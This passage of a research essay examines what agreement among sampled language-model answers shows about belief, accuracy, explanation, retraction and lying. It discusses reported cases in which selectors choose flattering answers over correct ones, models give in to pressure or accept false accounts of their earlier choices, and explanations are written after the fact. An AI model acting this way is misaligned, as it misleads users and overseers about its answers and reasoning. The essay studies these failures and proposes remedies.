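The count is very good evidence of what the model tends to answer. If the model answered "no" only half the time, the chance of getting at least 80 "no" answers out of 100 would be less than one in a billion. "No" is therefore almost certainly its most probable answer, with a true share between about 71% and 87%. More samples would narrow that range but would still only measure how often the model gives that answer.

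### Vote share, credence, stated confidence and accuracy

The figure of 80% could describe four different things:

- **Vote share:** how many of the samples give the answer.
- **Credence:** how strongly the model believes the answer, if it believes anything.
- **Stated confidence:** the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Chance of being right:** how often the system is right on questions of this kind. (The answer about 1001 is simply right, so the chance has to refer to a larger set of questions.)

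A biased coin shows how a model's vote share, credence, stated confidence and chance of being right can differ. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that someone who wants to predict a toss correctly should always name the more likely side. Suppose a model reads a record in which a coin landed heads 70% of the time, and a user asks it to predict the next toss. If it always says "heads", it can expect to be right 70% of the time. If it says "tails" in 30% of its answers to match the record, it can expect to be right only 58% of the time. A well-trained model would therefore have a vote share of 100% for "heads" and a credence of 70%. It might state a confidence of 90% because its training favoured answers that sound sure. If someone has secretly swapped the coin for a fair one, the prediction has a 50% chance of being right.

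Vote share can also be far below credence. A model asked to name a prime number below 10 might answer 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. Each answer gets 25% of the votes, but the model may be certain that all four numbers are prime.

### Doubts about reading confidence from answers

Researchers often treat the share of samples that give an answer as a measure of the model's confidence in it. Keeling and Street (2024) examine this practice in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If 95 out of 100 answers to the question of who directed *Fight Club* name David Fincher, researchers infer that the model is about 95% confident that he did. If 40 answers name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, they infer a confidence of about 40%. Researchers also ask the model to state its confidence, or measure the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked whether a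 claim is true or false.

Keeling and Street think that when researchers say "the model is 95% confident", they usually mean it literally, not as shorthand for a statistic about the model's outputs. Many of them want models to report their internal states honestly, and worry that a model might only imitate a well-calibrated person, someone who is right about 80% of the time when they claim to be 80% sure. That worry makes little sense unless the model has some confidence of its own that the imitation could misrepresent.

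This is a good argument about what researchers mean, but they could still be wrong. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual methods may fail to track credences even if models have them, in which case most of the published figures would be false.

Wagner and Abend give a more specific reason for doubt. They criticise the use of a model's output probabilities as estimates of how likely events are. Their argument also applies to vote shares, because vote shares among samples approximate those probabilities. In their view, the practice confuses estimating how often people write something, choosing the best response, and estimating how often something happens. Early training teaches a model to estimate how often people write something. For instance, models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because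 writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Later training with rewards favours the best response. A model earns the most reward by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring response, and only a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents this.

A vote share can therefore rise because training has made a model more decisive, with no change in its evidence. Lowering the temperature can also raise the share, but it would be strange if that made the model surer that 1001 isn't prime. The problem remains at a temperature of 1, where the samples follow the network's own probabilities, because the model predicting the coin would still answer "heads" every time with a credence of 70%.

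Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write down a probability for the event itself. This makes clear what the number refers to, though the number may still be wrong.

### Whether a belief forms during a run

The same count can also come from samples in quite different states. Each row below has 80 votes for "no", and the last column assumes every run reports its confidence accurately.

| What the 100 runs are like | Confidence in "no" that they would state |
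|---|---|
| All are undecided, and each picks "no" with a probability of 80% | 80% in every run |
| 80 are sure of "no" and 20 are sure of "yes" | 100% in 80 runs, 0% in 20 |
| 80 lean slightly towards "no" and 20 slightly towards "yes" | 55% in 80 runs, 45% in 20 |

In the first row, we can naturally attribute a single credence of 80% to the model. In the second row, no run has a credence near 80%, and the figure describes only the collection of runs, like the share of a group's members who hold a view.

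An experiment by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, helps to tell such cases apart. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, they sampled five passages in which the model reasoned without having to give a number. They then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability, which produced 750 probabilities per model and subject.

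They then calculated how much of the variation came from the passages:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in stated probabilities that comes from differences between passages, rather than from differences among answers that continue the same passage. It is 0 if the choice of passage makes no difference and 1 if the passage completely fixes the probability. It was typically around 0.5, so the passage explained about half the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case.

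This is fairly good evidence that runs form opinions as they reason. When two samples disagree about 1001, they may have reached different views rather than randomly expressing one undecided state. But 0.5 is a proportion, so it doesn't show how large the disagreements were. If all 25 probabilities for a patient were between 79% and 81%, the passage could still explain half the variation, even though the runs practically agreed. The other half isn't necessarily noise, because the model was told to reason further before giving a probability.

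The model's weights also seem to contribute something stable to what its runs believe. In a related test, Smolin and Wilder asked for probabilities and also for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Probabilities stated after one passage helped to predict decisions made after a different passage on the same case, though probabilities stated after the same passage as the decision were generally better predictors. Smolin and Wilder conclude that runs of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that attributing different beliefs to individual runs is sometimes useful. This gives some support both to the view that the model is the speaker and to the view that a sample is. A model may start out inclined to think that 1001 isn't prime, and a run may strengthen or reverse that inclination.

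### Stated confidence as evidence

If runs have beliefs of their own, asking each run how sure it is should be more informative than counting answers, provided that the run can judge how sure it is. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' reports of how sure they are are quite informative. In their main experiment, they gave nine models 500 cases in each subject and 16 prompts per case. They tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the responses to all the prompts. For the most capable models, this number explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive performance of the number they inferred from many responses.

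Weaker models were less coherent. If a bet wins two points when an event happens and loses one when it doesn't, anyone trying to maximize points should accept it when the event's probability is above a third. Some of the weaker models required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet than when it was presented as a threshold. An interpretationist could reasonably attribute degrees of belief to the strongest models on this evidence, at least for yes-or-no decisions like these. However, the experiment mainly tests whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, which they can be even when they are wrong.

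A model's stated confidence can be useless for predicting which of its answers are right. Sakai and colleagues had their small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judge whether its own answers were true. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the model's own judgments as the scores, the chance was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 that guessing would give. With agreement within groups of eight samples as the score, it was about 0.70.

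Overall, 35.4% of the group answers were right. The figure was only 32.1% for the quarter in which the model expressed the most confidence, but about 59% for the quarter with the most agreement. Averaging eight self-assessments raised their score to 0.61. Sakai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small model and the high temperature of 1.5, so we probably can't infer much about current large models from it. It does show that agreement can be informative when a model's own judgment isn't. But a good predictor of accuracy needn't be a belief. For example, the time a student takes over an exam question may predict mistakes without being the student's credence.

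Models also have limited insight into their reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. A simple formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted its new choices 80% of the time. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one identified by the formula only 61% of the time. Guessing among four attributes would give 25%, so the models' explanations were informative but unreliable. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning a stable pattern in behaviour that the model can only partly describe.

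### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

Agreement could still be a good reason for the user to believe the answer, whatever the model believes. The classic argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

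$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if samples are independent and each is more likely than not to be correct, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the theorem as the basis for taking votes in competition mathematics, but explains that it fails in practice because a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes.

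Samples that have no contact with each other can still share mistakes, because they answer the same question and p, the chance that a sample is right, varies from one question to the next. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70 yes-or-no questions, and 10% of the time on another 30 that contain a trap. Its average accuracy is 66%. If each sample had an independent 66% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 samples would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the majority is right on practically all of the 70 questions and wrong on practically all of the 30, so its accuracy is about 70%.

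In this example, about 90% of the samples agree on every question, whether or not there is a trap, so a user can't tell from the vote share which questions have traps. A user who sees 90% agreement and knows nothing else about the question should be 70% confident in the answer.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. With enough samples, a vote returns the model's most probable answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which that answer is right. They examined 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, for each of 500 competition problems. Single samples were right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, although at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems.

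Their data also make it harder to treat the vote share as a credence. More than half the samples gave the right answer on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong, but the right answer won because the wrong ones were scattered. If the vote share were the model's credence, the system would have returned answers on those problems that the model thought were probably wrong.

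The second limit in Bay and Yearick's analysis, the correlation ceiling, is easy to confuse with the first. The formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between samples, however many samples are drawn. According to Bay and Yearick, the formula correctly describes how precisely the samples measure a model's average accuracy on a test, but not how well a vote chooses an answer. On two sets of maths problems, with 10,000 samples per problem, they found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61, so those 10,000 samples were worth only about two independent ones for estimating average accuracy. Almost all of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. The Llama model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed across five separate sessions.

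Repeating a vote therefore doesn't reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning multi-step tasks with software tools. When a vote among independent samples from Qwen3.5-9B picked a wrong plan, a fresh vote picked the same plan in 24 of 25 cases. Changing how the candidates are generated can reveal more. When a tree-based method with GPT-4o-mini produced a wrong winner, independent sampling produced the same one in only 5 of 22 cases. A user could treat a different winner as a warning, but the two methods can also agree on a wrong plan, as they did with Qwen on 14 of 15 tasks.

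Statistical guarantees for voting have the same limitation. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps sampling until one answer has a clear enough lead, and may refuse to answer if the lead stays too small. On a set of difficult maths problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were right, though it refused many questions. Liu and colleagues stress that their guarantees concern the model's most probable answer. The system identifies that answer with the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

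### Different models and debates

One way to avoid shared mistakes is to ask different models. This is easiest to see with numerical estimates. If a model's guesses are off by b on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the mean of n independent guesses is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More samples reduce the second term but leave b unchanged. If a model guesses people's weights 20 pounds too low on average, the average of a thousand guesses will still be about 20 pounds too low. Adding guesses from a second model that guesses too high could correct the error.

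Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared sampling one model repeatedly with combining answers from different models. They had three models estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. For the two weight tasks, they sampled each model 15 times per image at each of five temperatures. The best strategy was to take the median of one answer from each model at temperature zero, which beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Random variation within a model brought no significant benefit. The study used only 100 images per task and three models that are now old, so the size of the advantage may not generalize.

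Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Agreement among models is better evidence than agreement among samples from one model only to the extent that the models' mistakes differ.

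Another approach is to let the runs discuss the question. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents running the same model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Most of the benefit that people credit to debate therefore seems to come from combining several answers. There were exceptions, such as medical questions with the Qwen model, where some forms of debate scored about two points higher than a vote.

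Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent's belief consists of three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees an answer from another agent with the same belief and adds one count for it. With a probability of 60% its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6, and with a probability of 40% it falls to 3/6:

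$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

Agreement has increased, although on average the belief hasn't changed. Two agents with the original belief give the same answer 52% of the time. If both see the same message and update, they agree about 53% of the time, and agreement keeps rising with further messages. A debate can therefore increase agreement without making the answers more accurate.

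This calculation assumes that agents only count one another's answers. An agent that receives "7 × 143" and checks the multiplication has gained a reason, which should make its belief more accurate. But average accuracy in the experiments stayed nearly flat from round to round, so these small models apparently didn't gain much from one another's reasons.

### People who answer the same question repeatedly

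People also change their answers, but we still think they have beliefs. Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, gave 41 psychology students 60 statements, such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society". Six times over two days, the students marked each statement as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they repeated their first answer 92% of the time.

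When a student gave one answer four or five times out of six, their average confidence was 66.45 on the occasions when they gave it and 56.59 when they gave the other one. Koriat and Adiv explain this with what they call the self-consistency model, which resembles self-consistency voting but takes place within a single decision. A person brings to mind a handful of considerations, goes with the majority, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. If 70% of the considerations a person might think of favour "true", a sample of seven will occasionally favour "false", but usually by a narrow margin, so the person feels less sure. They measure agreement with

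$$1 - \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the proportion of considerations on one side. The result is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for complete agreement. A split of 80 to 20 gives only 0.6, so even in a theory that derives confidence from agreement, the two aren't the same number.

On this account, confidence reflects how likely a person is to give the same answer again. The students were more likely to repeat answers they had felt sure of. The statements had no official right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more confident answers were more accurate. Agreement among a model's samples is likewise best as a measure of how likely the model is to repeat an answer.

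The comparison gives some support to the idea that a model can have a belief even though its samples disagree. But a student's considerations come together in one mind, which produces both the answer and the feeling of confidence. Separate samples are combined only at the vote, by a program that counts them and has no feeling of confidence.

Combining a person's answers can also improve them. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses at the same quantity is, on the whole, more accurate than either guess. Averaging reduces the squared error because some of the random variation cancels out, though the person's lasting bias remains.

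Suppose a woman guesses that a tower is 60 metres tall and, some weeks later, that it is 80 metres tall. The average is 70, but she never gave that figure, and if she had bought a rope to reach the top, she would have bought 60 metres the first time and 80 the second. This counts against saying that she believed 70 all along, although one could treat both guesses as imperfect expressions of an opinion centred on 70, and she might well have agreed that 70 was a reasonable estimate if someone had asked.

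The accuracy of the average doesn't show that she believed it either. If her husband had made the second guess, the average would still be 70, and averaging two people's guesses might be an even more accurate method, but neither of them would believe that the tower was 70 metres tall. Once she learns the average and adopts it as her estimate, she does believe it. A model that receives the result of a vote in a later run could perhaps do the same, but by then the result has usually gone to the user.

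## Whether the answer can be explained, withdrawn or a lie

A user may ask for the reasons behind an answer, point out a mistake in it, or complain that it was a lie. Brandom and MacFarlane expect a speaker to defend a claim or take it back. But in a system that combines samples, the runs behind the answer have ended by the time the user replies, and whatever receives the reply may have no record of them.

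### Which reasons support a majority answer

In the vote on 1001, samples 1 and 2 answered "no" because they had found the factors 7 and 11, while sample 4 answered "no" because of its false claim about digits. It isn't obvious which of these reasons, if any, is the system's reason for answering "no".

Lackey discusses a similar problem in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. Ninety-nine prison guards all have good evidence that exactly one inmate is planning to escape. For a third of them the evidence points to Alan, for a third to Bart and for a third to Chris. All of them believe that somebody is planning an escape, but two thirds believe it isn't Alan, two thirds believe it isn't Bart and two thirds believe it isn't Chris. If the group believes whatever most of its members believe on good grounds, it believes both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is. Lackey concludes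 that agreement isn't enough to justify a group's belief, and that the members' grounds must also fit together.

The grounds for "no" on 1001 are inconsistent. 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so it can't also be divisible by 3, as sample 4 implies. Ignoring sample 4 because its reason was bad leaves only two of the five samples supporting "no" on good grounds. Lackey suggests that a "significant percentage" of the members must be justified, and it is unclear whether 40% would be enough. By her standard, a vote can therefore return a correct answer that the system isn't justified in believing.

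Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, asks what a group's reason is when the members' grounds differ without conflicting. In Brown's example, 60 of 100 museum guards believe that a colleague is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, 20 suspect Bernard and 20 suspect Cecil, and all three could be guilty. The discovery that Albert was planning a surprise party would undermine the group's belief only if that belief rests on the suspicion about him.

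Picking one suspicion as the group's reason would be arbitrary. Combining all three, which Brown thinks would be natural for Lackey, doesn't work either, because no guard holds all three. Also, if new evidence cleared Albert and Bernard, a belief based on all three suspicions should survive because Cecil would still be under suspicion, but 40 guards would change their minds and the majority would disappear. The vote on 1001 has the same problem. If samples 1 and 4 lost their votes, "yes" would win by 2 to 1, even though the factorisation in sample 2 is correct.

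Brown's own proposal is that a group's reason for believing something is whatever reason causes the belief in the right way. This can differ from every member's reason. For example, a company's members might all believe, based on the evidence, that the company isn't polluting a river, while the company believes this because of its profits and would keep believing it if the evidence changed.

Brown describes several ways the guards could form a group belief. Brown isn't writing about AI, but these correspond quite well to the three kinds of aggregator. If the guards meet and share their evidence, their belief can rest on all three suspicions, much as a synthesiser can combine the factors 7 and 11 into 7 × 11 × 13. If they appoint one guard to decide, the group's reason is that guard's reason, which is roughly how selection looks to the user. If the belief comes from a reliable procedure, it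 may be justified without resting on any reason. A vote seems to be like this, and the accurate reply to "Why did you say that?" would be that three of the five runs gave that answer.

The comparison is less convincing for selectors. The user reads that 1001 = 11 × 91, but the system returned sample 2 because of its score. If the score was high because the sample was long, then on Brown's causal account the factorisation isn't the system's reason. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on people's preferences between answers after swapping some of the labels at random. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information, and the correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

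Haixin Dang, a philosopher of science whom Brown discusses, argues that a research team can be justified in asserting a result even if its members disagree about why it is true, partly because different methods go wrong in different ways. Brown replies that a practice can be good for inquiry in general without justifying belief in a particular result. Dang's argument is also weaker for samples from one model, because those samples tend to share mistakes.

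### Explanations written afterwards

Suppose the user replies "Why?" after the vote on 1001. A new run receives the conversation and probably writes something like "Because 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13." This is an excellent reason to believe the answer, but it isn't a report of how the system reached it. The new run could write the same thing even if every sample in the majority had relied on the false claim about digits.

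*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later explanation as evidence of an earlier reason. In its example game, a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the temperature is zero until the user asks for the number, every game is in the same state up to that point. If the model then answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it can't have chosen either number beforehand. An explanation written after a vote is even weaker evidence, because the run that writes it has no access to the samples or the count.

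Access to earlier reasoning can greatly affect how a model describes its own choices. Wu had 15 models choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one and asked them to elaborate. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the conversation contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, but six still almost never did. When a vote returns only "no", the next run is in a similar position, because it has the answer but not the reasoning.

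People aren't much better at this. In a related experiment by Wu, 50 people failed to report 91% of the swaps, and some praised features of the response they had rejected. So inventing an explanation afterwards doesn't disqualify a system as a speaker, but the explanation is poor evidence of why the system answered as it did.

A synthesiser has an advantage because it reads the samples before answering, so it can compare their reasons and point out that the claim about digits is false. A selected sample at least comes with its own reasoning, but that reasoning may not have produced its answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* presents evidence that, on multiple-choice questions, models from three families sometimes settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it.

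Researchers disagree about how to detect unfaithful reasoning. One common test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2026). Access to the samples makes an accurate explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one.

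### Withdrawing an answer

According to *Nevermind* (2024), a retraction is a proposal to return a conversation to an earlier state, as if the speaker had not made the claim, and the listener can reject the proposal. Suppose an unlucky draw has produced three votes for "yes" and two for "no", so the system has told a user that 1001 is prime. The user replies that 7 × 143 = 1001. In the simplest version of each design, the system treats this objection like any other message and draws new samples:

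| Design | What the new runs can read | What decides whether to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | The question, the word "yes" and the objection | A new vote |
| Selection | The question, the sample the user received and the objection | The selector's scores for the new samples |
| Synthesis | The question, the synthesiser's answer and the objection, plus the earlier samples if the system keeps them | A new run of the synthesiser |

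Under voting and selection, the new runs that respond to the user's objection can't read the two earlier samples that answered "no", although those samples would have supported the user. The withdrawal is also an aggregated answer. Five new runs might split 3 to 2 over whether the objection is correct, and a selector trained on users' ratings might choose an apology because people like apologies.

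The new runs may defend the first answer even though none of them produced it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer, but not when the researchers attributed it to a different model. After a vote, the conversation shows "yes" as the model's own answer, so a similar bias could affect the new runs.

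Models can also give in too easily. When Wu correctly reminded models of their choice but explicitly pressured them to change it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time (across 13 of the 15 models). For Brandom, a speaker is supposed to withdraw a claim because they can't defend it, so giving in to pressure isn't the kind of withdrawal he has in mind.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely retracted wrong answers without prompting, even when they could recognise the same mistakes in a separate interaction. Whether a model retracted depended on a momentary internal state, which the researchers read with a probe and interpreted as the model's belief about whether its answer was correct. Changing that state changed the model's behaviour. A run that withdraws an answer can therefore express something like a belief. But if the answer came from a vote, it would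 be odd to call the withdrawal a change of mind, because the run that withdraws "yes" never held the earlier view.

A withdrawal stays in the conversation, where later runs can read it, but it doesn't affect other conversations. If a new user asks about 1001, another unlucky draw can still return "yes". A person who admitted the mistake to one friend and then repeated the claim to the next would hardly have withdrawn it. An ordinary chatbot with fixed weights has the same problem, so it isn't specific to aggregation.

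A system's access to its earlier work in a conversation depends partly on the provider. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-5.6 models make reasoning from earlier turns available by default, while older models don't. Developers can change this setting, but they can read only a summary of the reasoning. The service also removes saved reasoning in some cases, such as when a developer switches to a different model family.

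According to OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models, they support both saved reasoning and pro mode, but OpenAI doesn't specify how the two work together. If pro mode makes several attempts, the saved reasoning might include all of them, only the attempt behind the final answer, or a synthesiser's notes. A later run could report disagreement among the attempts only if the saved reasoning contained some trace of it.

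### A false answer from honest samples

Suppose a student asks whether her proof is valid, and the proof contains a mistake. The system draws ten samples. Nine find the mistake, but the tenth misses it and concludes that the proof is valid. Every sample sincerely reports its conclusion. But the selector learned from users' ratings, and users rate praise highly, so it gives the student the tenth sample. If one sample in ten misses the mistake, a system that draws 64 samples will have at least one flattering answer to choose about 99.9% of the time.

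On Lackey's account, a group lies if it asserts something it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about it. If the samples have beliefs, the system probably believes the proof is invalid, since nine out of ten believe this for the same reason. But none of the samples intends to deceive the student, and a selector that only calculates scores has no intentions. So the system doesn't seem to have lied.

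Marsili reaches a different result because he thinks lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, he imagines that Volkswagen keeps denying its board's part in the emissions scandal after everyone has seen the proof, because the denial protects the board from conviction. Nobody could believe the denial, but it is still a lie. He also thinks a group can lie without firmly believing its claim is false, as long as it is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

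If the composite system's confidence depends on its samples, a nine-to-one split easily meets this condition, and the system would have lied, provided it can make assertions at all. However, Marsili leaves open how to combine members' conflicting degrees of confidence. If the system instead believes whatever the selector returns, it believed the proof was valid and made an honest mistake. Lackey objects to similar accounts of human groups because they would let a tobacco company avoid lying by voting to accept that smoking is safe.

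*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) describes a case closer to the student's. At a press conference, someone asks a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is safe if its coating is crushed. She guesses that the company thinks so and says yes. Most of the board believe it isn't safe, because they have seen confidential tests. The company has asserted something it believes to be false, although nobody meant to deceive the public. The spokesperson is like the tenth sample, and the board is like the other nine.

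Hyska then supposes that an executive deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed, so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive. Excusing the company would defeat Lackey's purpose of stopping groups from evading responsibility. But to count this as a lie, Lackey would have to accept that a group can intend something that few or none of its members are aware of. This is hard to reconcile with her view that a group can have a state its members lack only if one person can have that state on another's behalf, since nobody can intend something for someone else.

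The provider's staff could be in the executive's position. If they installed the selector because it flatters users, knowing that it suppresses correct answers, they have arranged a deception even if they never see the student's proof. But staff who looked only at the selector's scores might not notice the problem. Wu also tested how well reward models trained on swapped labels chose among up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the scores the models gave them still rose as the number of candidates increased.

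To test whether deception explains a false answer, Shkolnikov suggests checking whether the system favours a falsehood more when misleading someone brings an advantage. One could adapt this by giving the selector both valid and invalid proofs. If it favours praise equally in both cases, it is indifferent to the truth, which is closer to what philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call bullshit than to deception. In one of Marsili's examples, BP declares the chemicals it sprayed on an oil spill safe without having checked. Even if the selector did favour praise more when it was false, the aim of misleading might come from its training. Shkolnikov compares such a system to a person reading out a misleading script.

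Each view about who is speaking has its own implications for the student's case:

| Speaker | Did it lie? |
|---|---|
| The model | No. Most of its runs found the mistake. |
| The tenth sample | No. It made an honest mistake. |
| The selector | Not if it only predicts ratings. A model judge that found the mistake and chose the praise anyway may have lied. |
| The whole system | On Marsili's account, yes, if its confidence follows its samples. On Lackey's account, not without an intention to be deceptive. |
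| The provider | Not if its staff were unaware of the problem. If they knew, the case for a lie is stronger, although they had no view about this proof. |
| Nobody | No, because there was no assertion. |

Somebody may be to blame even if nobody lied. A shopkeeper who rigs a set of scales deceives customers, although the scales don't assert anything. A provider that knowingly installs a selector that favors flattering answers does much the same.

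### Making a system answerable

Developers can't give a vote counter anything to lose, but they can make it much easier for a system to give reasons and withdraw claims. They could start by recording every sample, along with the vote count or the selector's scores. Without the rejected samples, the student can't learn that nine runs found a mistake in her proof. OpenAI's multi-agent feature already does part of this by labelling each run's output for developers. Storage time needn't be an obstacle, since under OpenAI's *Conversation state*, items in saved conversations are exempt from a 30-day limit.

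Later runs also need access to the record. A run that could read all five samples on 1001 could explain that "no" won by 3 to 2, that two of those three samples found factors, and that the third relied on a false claim. Labelling the samples as the work of other runs might make the later run less likely to defend their mistakes. The main drawback is cost, because OpenAI charges again for earlier input each time a developer continues a chain of responses, and five long samples would add a lot of text.

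Corrections should also carry over to new conversations. After accepting that 7 × 143 = 1001, the system could store this fact and supply it to its runs whenever someone asks about 1001. It would have to check each correction first, or a user who insisted that 1001 was prime could spread the mistake to everyone else. Such checks are easy for a multiplication but not for a disputed point of law. Within a conversation, adding a correction at the end is better than rewriting the earlier answer because it leaves the original claim on record. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, editing earlier messages can also cause the service to discard the reasoning that followed them.
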